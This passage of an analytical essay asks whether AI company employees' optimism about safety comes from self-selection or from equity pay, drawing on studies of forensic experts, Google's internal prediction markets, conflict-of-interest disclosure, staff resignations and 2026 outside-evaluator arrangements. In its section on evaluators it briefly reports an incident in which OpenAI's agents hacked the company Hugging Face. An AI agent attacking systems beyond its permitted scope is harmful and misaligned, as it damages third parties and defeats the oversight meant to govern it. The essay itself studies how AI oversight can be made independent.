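The experts may have been sincere. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that participants still thought the problem affected other people, even after the researchers sent them the scores so that they could see how they compared. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist, told the magazine that his colleagues "truly believe" that who hires them makes no difference. But a hired gun, who knowingly favors the side that pays, would claim the same. In the Volokh Conspiracy's view, the bias was mostly unconscious, though a few of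 the experts may have been hired guns.

In a real trial, sorting adds to this effect. Popular Science's *Researchers Expose Troubling Bias In Forensic Psychology* (2013) points out that lawyers may call only the experts who support their case. As a rough calculation, suppose experts have no allegiance, but their scores for the same offender vary independently along a bell curve. Each side consults two experts and calls the one whose score it prefers. The scores of the two who testify will differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, which is more than the largest effect in the experiment. With five experts to choose from on each side, the average difference is 2.33 standard deviations.

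An experiment can prove that influence exists without showing that it causes most of the disagreement in court. The jury sees the effects of self-selection and influence together and can't tell them apart.

### Funding that changes a field but no one's mind

Money can also affect a whole field of research. In *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017), Holman and Bruner used a mathematical model and the history of medicine to argue that industry funding can bias a field even if every scientist in it remains honest. It is enough for scientists to differ in their methods and for the field to reward merit. This differs from the usual worry about industry-funded science, which is that a company's grant corrupts the scientist who takes it.

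Here is a much simpler version with invented numbers. Half the researchers who study a drug use a method that tends to make it look good, and half use one that tends to make it look bad. All chose their method in good faith. The manufacturer funds only the first group, which can then run twice as many studies as the second. Universities fill new posts in proportion to how many studies each group has published, and new researchers keep the method they learned from their teachers.

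If a share $s$ of researchers use the favourable method, the share in the next generation is

$$s' = \frac{2s}{2s + (1-s)} = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

The share starts at 50 percent and rises to 67 percent after one generation, 80 percent after two and 89 percent after three. The universities have only promoted productive people, and nobody has taken a bribe or changed their mind. But if everyone had used the same method at the start, the manufacturer would have had no differences in method to select from, and the share would not have changed.

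In the case of the optimism gap, this would be sorting caused by money, as when an offer of equity attracts the applicants who think most highly of the company. The manufacturer doesn't need to know which method is right, only which one helps it. A model like this shows what can happen, but not how often. In practice, rival funders, regulators and an occasional drug that fails badly would slow the process.

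### Comparing the fields

| Study | Design | What it measured | Sorting found | Influence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | Games; surveys before and after a course | Behaviour, values, beliefs about others | Not separated | Some, weak |
| Frey and Meier | Real donations over five semesters | Behaviour | Yes, mostly in business | None detected |
| Bauman and Rose | Real donations, with course records | Behaviour | Yes, for majors | Only for non-majors |
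| Fischer and colleagues | Students at different stages in eight fields | Political beliefs | Yes | Yes, in economics |
| Sundemo and Löfgren | Three intakes and a control group | Values | Not the main question | Yes |
| Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues | One course, followed over time | Self-interest | Yes | None detected |
| Girardi and colleagues | Four courses, followed over time | Values and beliefs | Not the main question | Little or none |
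| Gill and colleagues | Tested at university, then followed into jobs | Trustworthiness | Yes | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues | Bankers' own home purchases | Beliefs, inferred from behaviour | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| McNichols and O'Brien | Companies that analysts add and drop | Published opinions | Yes, of companies | Not tested |
| Murrie and colleagues | Experimenters assigned a side | Judgements of risk | Excluded by design | Yes, for some |
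| Holman and Bruner | Mathematical model and history | Results of a whole field | Yes, in the model | None needed |

Five of the studies compared people at or before entry, and in each one the newcomers already differed from the comparison group. The results on influence depend heavily on the study design. Researchers who followed students through economics courses disagree about whether the courses changed them, while the one experiment that assigned people to a side found a clear effect. The forensic experts, unlike the students, also had a client who wanted a particular answer. AI builders are closer to the experts in this respect, because their employers would much rather hear that the next model is safe.

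Most of the evidence for sorting in the table is about generosity and trustworthiness, which are poor guides to a person's forecasts, since a generous engineer can still be far too hopeful. The forensic experts' risk score is the outcome most like a judgement about AI safety, because it is an estimate of danger that depends partly on opinion, and the evidence from that work supports influence. The best evidence that sorting also affects forecasts is still the British survey of entrepreneurs, who were already too hopeful about their finances when they were employees.

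## What do hiring, vesting and resignations show about AI company staff?

Some AI company employees say publicly that AI could kill everyone, although they presumably own shares in the company building it. Pay therefore doesn't always make people optimistic about safety, but we can't tell from their statements whether they would be even more worried without the shares. Bets that Google employees made in the 2000s are a better guide to how such beliefs change. Newer employees made more optimistic bets, and employees overall became briefly more optimistic after the share price rose.

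### Betting on Google's deadlines

From April 2005 to September 2007, Google let employees bet on whether it would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time or reaching a certain number of Gmail users. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, found that the bets were too optimistic. The detailed figures come from their 2013 working paper of the same title, and the published figures may differ slightly.

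The 1,465 traders bought and sold securities that paid out if a given outcome happened, so the price reflected how likely they thought it was. They traded in an artificial currency, which Google converted each quarter into raffle tickets for prizes worth about $25 to $100 per active trader. On average, they overpriced the outcomes that were best for Google by about 10 percentage points. The bias was largest for project deadlines, at about 24 points, so a project priced at an even chance of finishing on time really had only about a one in four chance. Traders weren't detectably overoptimistic about product quality or demand for Google's products, and they were too pessimistic about events outside the company.

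Some of this may have been flattery, since managers could see the prices on the company's home page. But traders also bet heavily against one hiring goal that Google had missed for six quarters, and an executive joked to staff about the lack of "brown-nosing" at the company.

Newer employees bet more optimistically than those who had joined earlier. On a scale from −1 (betting on the worst outcome) to +1 (betting on the best), employees' bets were 0.067 higher for each year later they had joined, with a standard error of 0.031. The difference is small and only just statistically significant.

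Sorting would make newer employees more optimistic than longer-serving ones if hopeful people chose Google and then became more realistic or left. The size of a person's stake doesn't explain this pattern well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's companion study, *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, reports that later hires had received fewer shares because grants shrank as Google grew, so the more hopeful employees tended to have less equity.

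But the newcomers may have been inexperienced rather than unusually hopeful. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suspect that they mistook targets for forecasts. Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet 65 percent of the time, and new graduates might not have known this. They might have been just as naive about deadlines at a bank. To tell inexperience from optimism, we would need bets from similar graduates who worked elsewhere.

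Google's head of human resources later wrote that the company had used stock as a recruiting screen, on the theory that only "risk-seeking, entrepreneurial types" would take a large pay cut to get it.

Sorting can't explain the effect of the share price, because the company employed nearly the same people from one day to the next. When Google's shares rose by 2 percent, a fairly typical daily movement, traders priced good outcomes 3 to 4 points higher. The estimate ranges from 2.6 to 5.1 points, depending on which other factors the calculation controls for. The link is clear only for the previous day's rise, and the effect was gone within two days.

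Good news about Google doesn't explain this either, because Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared prediction market prices with what eventually happened. News that really made a deadline easier to meet wouldn't have shown up as excess optimism. They conclude that the rise in the share price put employees in a better mood. If the added wealth had made them optimistic, the optimism should have lasted, because an employee whose shares went up on Monday was usually still richer on Thursday.

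Ownership may still matter because it gives people a reason to care about the share price. In the companion study, employees with larger grants reported bigger swings in job satisfaction when the price moved. This evidence is indirect, since satisfaction is not a forecast and the grants weren't assigned at random. Similarly, in opinion polls from the same years, Americans with more than $5,000 invested became more confident about the economy on days when the stock market rose, while other people's confidence didn't detectably change. But that may only be because investors are more likely to follow market news.

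Colleagues probably influenced each other's bets too. An earlier version of the research, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that people who sat within a few feet of each other tended to trade alike.

By the end of the period the optimism had disappeared. Traders who had done well bet against it, and those who had done badly were more likely to stop trading. Google's employees found out every quarter whether they had been right, but people forecasting the long-term safety of AI can't check their forecasts that way.

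### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 looks at first like good evidence against a pay effect. According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest. Coxon left after four months because he was worried about safety.

But both explanations can account for what he did. If sorting is at work, he left because he disagreed with the company's course, as people who disagree tend to do. If pay affects belief, he hadn't been there long enough for the shares to influence him, and colleagues with more to lose may have talked themselves out of the same worry. To tell which is right, we would need to know what Coxon and his colleagues believed before they joined.

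He also still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could make his sacrifice smaller than it appears. Someone who already has $5 million will miss another $500,000 less than someone with no savings (both figures are invented). But those shares would probably lose value if the whole industry slowed down, so he was warning against something in which he still had a financial interest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, so whatever effect the shares had on his beliefs, they didn't make him confident.

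Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Unvested shares may have kept them hopeful until then, or they may already have been worried and waited because leaving earlier would have cost them money. The date of a resignation shows when somebody was willing to leave, which may be long after she changed her mind.

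Staff who resign publicly are also a small and unusual group. Those who quietly leave out of fear don't make the news, and neither do those who leave for a better offer. A collection of public resignations would make departing staff look alarmed even if most of them were cheerful.

### Staying while worried

After Coxon's announcement, two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of it. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than humans does what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

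Both men work on safety, so neither is a builder in the sense used here. But they presumably own the same kind of equity as builders, so their statements are evidence against the idea that owning equity prevents people from seeing the danger.

They aren't evidence against a smaller effect. Suppose Hubinger would have said 20 percent without any shares and says 12 percent with them (both numbers are invented). Pay would have lowered his estimate by 8 points, and he would still sound very worried. He would give the same answer today if he had always thought 12 percent and pay had had no effect.

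Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If true, this would count against a simple pay theory, because senior employees usually have the most equity. It resembles the result from Google, where people who had been there longer were less hopeful. However, senior staff may have joined when Anthropic was smaller and attracted mainly people worried about AI. They may also see more of the alarming test results. His claim is also one man's impression of his colleagues, who may not be typical of the company, let alone the industry.

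According to Marks, companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear that "less responsible" competitors will get there first. Coxon similarly said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but think no rival would be as responsible as they are, so they have the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely.

This comparative optimism lets a frightened person keep working. It may also be the belief that pay can influence most easily. An engineer who wants to keep her job and her shares only has to believe that her company is more careful than its rivals, and she knows much less about what happens inside them. That could be easier than persuading herself that AI is safe after a bad week of testing. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Even if pay had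 changed the engineer's view of the competition, she would appear as worried as anyone else in a survey that asked only about the danger.

People who move from one AI company to another could help to test whether self-selection or pay explains their optimism. Suppose an engineer leaves company A for company B. If she already thought B was more responsible, that belief may have led her to move. If she rated them equally and came to prefer B only after joining, something about the new job changed her mind, perhaps her new shares, but possibly her new colleagues or what she learned about B from the inside. An engineer who still owned shares in A would be especially informative, because she would have a financial reason to think well of A while working for B.

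In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. The letter suggests that Hubinger and Marks are not isolated cases. Some signatories were probably acting against their own financial interest, since a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares.

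Still, a person can sign the letter because they want a way to slow AI down, even if they think it will very probably turn out well, just as people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. An employee who trusts her own company could sign because a slowdown that applied to everyone would remove the need to race. It's also hard to infer the views of people who didn't sign. Some were presumably less worried, but others may have been afraid of annoying their managers or may never have seen the letter.

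### What each explanation predicts

A researcher could learn more by asking the same people the same questions at several points in their careers. Self-selection and a pay effect predict different answers, although at most points other factors could produce the same answers.

| When | If sorting explains the optimism | If pay explains it | What could mislead us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Future staff are already more hopeful than similar people who never join | Future staff are no more hopeful than those people | Some may already be hoping for a job |
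| During employment | Individuals don't change much, but the average rises as doubters leave | Individuals become more hopeful, or react less to bad news, than similar people without shares | Inside information and colleagues |
| When the share price jumps | No change in beliefs about safety | Large shareholders become more hopeful, and stay so while the price is high | A good mood that lasts a day or two |
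| When shares vest | Individuals don't change, but some doubters leave | Individuals have less need to believe that they should stay | People who had been waiting to leave |
| When staff can sell | No change | Those who sell become less hopeful | Doubters may be the first to sell |
| After leaving | Optimism remains | Optimism fades once the shares are gone | People often leave because they have changed their minds |

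Vesting and selling shares test the effect of pay on different beliefs. An engineer who resigns before her shares vest loses them, so she has a reason to think that staying is right. Once they vest, she no longer has that reason, because she keeps the shares even if she leaves. But she still gets richer if the company succeeds, so until she sells the shares, she has as much reason as before to hope that it will.

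A company that looks only at its employees' average belief could also miss the effects of vesting, because changes in who works there and in what they believe can cancel out. Suppose 80 of 100 employees put the chance of a good outcome at 70 percent and the other 20 put it at 40 percent, for an average of 64. Their shares vest, and 10 of the 20 less optimistic employees leave. The average among the remaining 90 rises to about 67, although nobody has changed their mind. If vesting also made each of those 90 people 3 percentage points less hopeful, the average would return to about 64.

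Following individual employees, including those who resign, can help researchers separate self-selection from the effect of pay. Vesting dates normally depend on hiring dates, so at a company with Anthropic's six-month rule, a researcher could compare employees who joined five months ago with those who joined seven months ago. Both groups have seen nearly the same events and had nearly the same time to absorb their colleagues' views, but only the second has any vested shares. The five-month group would have to include people like Coxon, who leave just before their shares vest.

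### The Anthropic listing as a test

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to sell the rest, though the terms allow some earlier sales. The co-founders and the largest shareholders must wait up to a year.

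OpenAI is still private. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman called September an "ill-advised moment to go public." On 4 November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

This makes OpenAI's staff a natural comparison group. They read the same news about AI as Anthropic's staff and do similar work, but they won't gain the right to sell on the same dates. Suppose that between April and June 2027 the average estimate of the chance that AI will turn out well falls from 60 to 54 percent among a group of Anthropic employees, and from 63 to 61 percent among a group at OpenAI. News that affected both groups equally would explain 2 points of Anthropic's fall. The other 4 would be evidence that being able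 to sell had made people less hopeful, unless something had happened at Anthropic alone, such as a serious accident. OpenAI's employees might also have sold shares privately, which would weaken the comparison.

The researcher should include every employee in each group, whether or not they sell shares, because the doubters may sell first.

The first day of trading is a poor test by itself, because selling 10 percent of her shares reduces an employee's stake too little. Anthropic had sold its shares to investors at $83, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that they ended the day at just over $97. An employee with 100,000 shares had a stake worth $8.3 million at the offer price. If she sold 10,000 of them at the closing price, she received about $970,000, and her remaining 90,000 shares were worth about $8.7 million, more than her whole stake at the offer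 price.

Public statements made around the listing won't be much use either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, and said the money from the listing "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing." He may well believe this, but someone who didn't would have had good reason to say the same that day.

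### Finding out what people believed before they joined

The first row of the table is the hardest to fill in, because nobody can go back and survey people before they were hired. But some of them recorded their views in papers, blog posts, forum arguments and predictions on forecasting websites, which are usually dated. The warnings about AI that Altman and Legg gave before or early in their careers as founders are examples. A researcher could compare what employees wrote before they were hired with what similar people who never joined an AI company wrote. The people scoring the texts shouldn't know who wrote them or where the writers later worked, so that their expectations don't influence the scores.

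These records are better for studying what people believed at the start than how their beliefs changed. Once someone works for an AI company, her manager may read her posts, and she may become more careful or stop writing. Her public optimism could then rise while her private opinion stayed the same. An anonymous survey would better measure what she thinks now, but to show change it would have to repeat the question she answered earlier.

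The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already asks the same experts for forecasts every month, and some of them will change jobs, but there may be too few to detect a small effect on their forecasts. Suppose 17 of its 339 experts joined AI companies, and individual estimates of some risk typically moved up or down by 15 points over the period for various reasons. The average change among the 17 would have to be about 10 points before a researcher could reliably distinguish it from chance.

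AI companies could get better evidence by surveying everyone who reaches the final round of interviews. Applicants who just miss out should resemble those who just get in, so if the two groups' beliefs differ a year later, the job has probably changed some people's minds. This comparison would remove most of the effect of self-selection, but it wouldn't separate the effect of owning shares from the effects of colleagues and inside information.

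A company could also run a prediction market for its staff, as Google did, with questions such as whether the next model will pass its safety tests on schedule. It would already know each trader's hiring date, vesting dates and number of shares. But a listed company has to be careful about creating inside information, which is why Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price. Managers may also dislike the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management had an internal market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project.

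## Why do the two explanations call for different remedies?

A remedy for one cause of builders' optimism can leave the other in place. In the invented survey, builders put the chance that AI will turn out well at 70 percent, the same people would have said 62 percent without their pay, and the comparison group says 50 percent. If a company removed the whole effect of pay, its builders would fall to 62 percent, still 12 points above the comparison group. If it kept the pay but chose its staff without regard to their beliefs, the new staff would start at 50 percent and pay would raise them to 58 percent, leaving a gap of 8 points.

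Both results assume that the effect of pay is reversible and equal for everyone, and that the workforce doesn't otherwise change. A builder who has defended her company for five years may stay hopeful after she sells her shares. If half of the 8-point effect persists, the builders' average falls only to 66. Pay may also have less effect on people who didn't seek out the work. If it raises their average by 4 points, a staff chosen without regard to belief averages 54 instead of 58. And when a company stops offering equity, some of its most hopeful people may move to a rival that still does. If 20 of its 100 builders leave, and those 20 would have averaged 82 without the effect of pay, the remaining 80 average 57.

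### Taking away the stake

If pay makes people optimistic, the obvious remedy is to pay them less in equity and more in cash. A company needn't do this for everyone. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, as its title suggests, is about the staff who assess danger. They would still depend on the company for a salary and spend time with colleagues who own shares, so some of the influence would probably remain.

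Paying in cash does not change the views of people who were already optimistic when they applied. If self-selection explains the whole gap, a company that switches its current staff to cash will still have builders who answer 70, and it may pay more to employ them.

Switching from equity to cash also removes a deterrent to less hopeful applicants, so later recruits may be less optimistic on average. A company that saw its average optimism fall might then wrongly conclude that holding shares had made its employees more optimistic. But doubters with no unvested shares to wait for may resign sooner, which would raise the average.

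A company can also keep granting shares but ask for people's judgment before they receive any. In the lawsuit experiment, students were less biased if they learned which side they were on only after reading the file. An AI company could ask each recruit, before making an offer, to write down which test results would convince her that a model was too dangerous to release. She could change her mind later, but she would have to explain why. Existing staff could write down such a standard before testing each new model, though they might make it lenient because they already own shares. Optimists might also choose a lenient standard, even if they own no shares.

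### Telling people about the stake

Disclosure is easier than any of these remedies. A company could state in every safety report that its authors own shares, and readers could take that into account. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse.

In one of their experiments, which Cain describes in his dissertation, 147 students played advisers or estimators. The advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, read an adviser's suggestion and earned money for an accurate estimate. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Half of the suggestions from advisers paid for high estimates carried a note in bold type disclosing that incentive.

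| Average (true value $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The estimators became more sceptical, but the gap between the suggestion and their own estimate grew by only about $2.50. Their average estimate of $18.14 was close to the true value only by coincidence. People in this experiment tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth, while individual estimates became more scattered and less accurate.

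Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, or he may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism he expects.

The advisers were also paid for accurate private estimates, and these hardly differed between the groups. The small rise among advisers with a conflict of interest could be due to chance. Disclosure therefore changed what people said much more than what they believed, so the result applies best to a builder who knows she sounds more optimistic than she is.

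The effect on advisers has been replicated. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) reported a similar experiment with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. When Sunita Sah repeated it, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. She found that disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates of the people they advised, but when she pooled the two studies, it left those people with less money.

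Disclosure doesn't always backfire. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it can reduce bias where people expect advisers to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that in the experiments with favourable results, advisers were often giving advice they knew to be false. Disclosure may shame a liar into stopping, but someone with a sincere bias doesn't think she is doing anything wrong. Cain is defending his own experiments, but the distinction between lying and sincere bias matters for AI, where the worry is mostly about sincere beliefs.

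In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid a conflict of interest. The advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, and they advised people who could see only a corner of it and had to guess the total. When advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, disclosure increased their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In a second experiment, they could choose between receiving $5 if the other person's guess was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63 percent chose the $10 option, which created a conflict of interest. When advisers knew they would have to disclose their choice, only 33 percent chose it, and the average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8.

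Disclosure worked in the second experiment by changing who had a stake. An AI company could do the same by letting its safety staff take cash instead of shares and publishing each person's choice. But employees who expect little from the shares give up little by refusing them, so those who choose cash might be less biased by money but also more pessimistic to begin with.

Readers may not allow for a conflict of interest even when they know about it. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly decided which of 838 reviewers at a medical journal would see authors' conflict declarations. Maderer's *Study* (2019), a university news release, reports that the declarations had no effect on the reviewers' recommendations. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary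 when advisers compete for clients. Competition is little help with a catastrophe, though, because someone who distrusts one AI company can't protect herself from its mistakes by buying from another.

### Hearing from people who said no

If sorting has made builders too hopeful, the missing opinions are those of people who could have done the work but declined it. A company could ask candidates who rejected its offers what they think, or try harder to hire them. Outsiders can also correct for sorting by giving less weight to builders' agreement.

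The engineers who join only if they put the chance of a good outcome above 60 percent show how much less. As before, individual estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, but now the average for the whole profession varies:

| Average among all engineers | Share who join | Average among those who join |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 67.5% |
| 40% | 16% | 70.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 76.0% |

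When the profession's average triples, the builders' average rises by less than 9 points. An outsider therefore learns very little from hearing that builders agree AI will probably turn out well, because builders would say so in all three cases. The share of engineers willing to join is far more informative, but it is hard to interpret in practice, since people also turn down jobs because of the salary or the commute, and a company never hears from those who didn't apply.

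Asking people who declined requires some care with numbers. In the middle row, the engineers who stay out average 34.2, so a panel with equal numbers of builders and refusers would average about 52, well above the profession's 40. To get the right answer, we have to weight each group by its size:

$$0.16 \times 70.5 + 0.84 \times 34.2 \approx 40$$

Self-selection is a reason to discount only the beliefs that affected who joined. If engineers took the job because they enjoy the work, regardless of their views on safety, their agreement about safety deserves the usual weight. A builder who says AI is very dangerous deserves extra attention, because people with that opinion usually don't take her job. The same warning from a safety researcher is less surprising.

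None of this protects against a pay effect. If a company hires a sceptic whose optimism is at 40 and gives her the usual equity, her optimism may rise to 48, and her colleagues might raise it further. Paying her in cash would prevent the effect of the equity but not her colleagues' influence. Consulting her from outside the company is safer, as long as she doesn't come to rely on the fees.

### When any company can go ahead alone

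Careful hiring at four companies doesn't help much if an optimistic founder is free to build anything at a fifth. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, for which Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, people who could each act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias towards action.

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways of doing this. People can share their evidence and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. If they can't communicate, each can lower their own estimate, as careful bidders do at auctions. Or they can keep their own opinions and let the group decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought."

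Almost any rule for deciding as a group improves on letting everyone act alone, even a deliberately silly one in which only the tallest person may decide. Their model implies these probabilities for five people whose errors are independent:

| Rule | Launches a project one standard deviation below zero | Launches a project one standard deviation above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may go ahead | 58% | Nearly 100% |
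| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

Choosing by height works because height is unrelated to optimism. Voting works even better because one person's mistake no longer decides the outcome, and it blocks few good projects.

Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back their research. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 led to guidelines for resuming the work.

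A vote among the heads of AI companies would be less reliable than the table suggests. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out, so a vote limited to those who can act excludes them. If all five voters founded their companies because they thought building AI was worthwhile, they will vote five to nil, a result determined by self-selection before the vote is held.

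Voting doesn't correct a pay effect either, because it cancels out people's biases only if those biases are at least partly independent. Suppose owning shares raises every voter's estimate by one standard deviation. The bad project in the table now looks neutral on average instead of harmful, so each person is as likely to vote for it as against it. The group then launches it half the time instead of 3 percent of the time.

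Widening the electorate helps with both problems. It also answers part of an objection that Bostrom and colleagues raise against their own argument. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of America's war in Vietnam, most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak, but the public might have voted for it. However, a wider vote on AI would include many people who know little about it, and somebody would have to enforce the result. In another of the paper's examples, four nations agree to abide by a vote on altering the climate, while a fifth wants to take part but intends to go ahead whatever the result. A national law against building some kind of AI would leave a similar problem, because it wouldn't bind other countries.

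### The evaluators and auditors of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says these "embedded" evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and question staff. An evaluator without shares has no direct reason to hope that the next model is safe, so the arrangement mainly addresses the pay effect.

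Using outside evaluators removes only part of the financial stake. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against significant business ties of this kind. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, so it would not pay them a fee.

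But even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to come back. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how this affected METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact.

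The companies also choose their evaluators, which reintroduces sorting. A company can pick an evaluator whose methods it likes, much as a lawyer picks an expert witness, without either side being dishonest. It may also influence which opinions reach the public. Reuters reports that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before, though Anthropic says evaluators it already knows decide what to publish. OpenAI says it doesn't seek to approve the full text but redacts confidential information.

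Evaluators' backgrounds also matter, because former AI company staff would have been through the same selection as builders. People at nonprofits that study AI risk have mostly been through a selection that favours those who worry. They should be good at spotting too much optimism about safety, but may be worse at spotting too much optimism about progress, which many of them probably share.

The White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, also involves outsiders. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The auditor addresses the pay effect in the same way an embedded evaluator does. The committee may not address it if its members own shares in the company.

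The accord does little about sorting. It doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, so a company could choose an auditor who already shares its outlook. The auditor also checks only whether the controls work as intended, so a company could pass every audit even if its builders were wrong to think the same controls would be enough for a much more powerful system.

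### Would independent judgment make the cause irrelevant?

One might reply that nobody needs to know why builders are optimistic. If people with no stake and no history of choosing the work make the important decisions, they correct for either cause. The invented survey can test this. In the table below, four kinds of panel rate the chance of a good outcome under three different explanations of the same 20-point gap, assuming that pay affects everyone equally:

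| Panel | All pay | Pay 8, sorting 12 | All sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| People like the builders, without a stake | 50 | 62 | 70 |
| People like the comparison group, with equity | 70 | 58 | 50 |
| People like the comparison group, without a stake | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last panel supports the argument because it gives the same answer in every column. Such a panel is hard to find, because most people who understand the newest systems well enough to judge them have worked at an AI company, wanted to, or made a career of worrying about those systems. Outsiders can learn on the job, but if the embedded evaluators stay for years, they will come to see the company's staff as colleagues and may start to hope for a job offer.

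An independent panel also isn't necessarily well informed. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test's specific settings. If builders' 70 partly reflects what they have seen at work, a panel's 50 may be less accurate even if the panel is unbiased.

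The cause matters again if the panel can only advise. A founder who has always been an optimist can dismiss its members as pessimists, whether or not they have a financial stake. A founder whose shares have influenced him may accept a standard he agreed to before the results came in, when he had less reason to argue with it. If the panel can stop a release, it doesn't have to persuade either founder.

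Most companies will have to make do with something like the middle two panels, and the choice between them depends on the cause of the optimism. Former builders who have sold their shares are a good check on the effect of pay. But if the cause is self-selection, they will also say 70, and the company will probably mistake that for independent confirmation.
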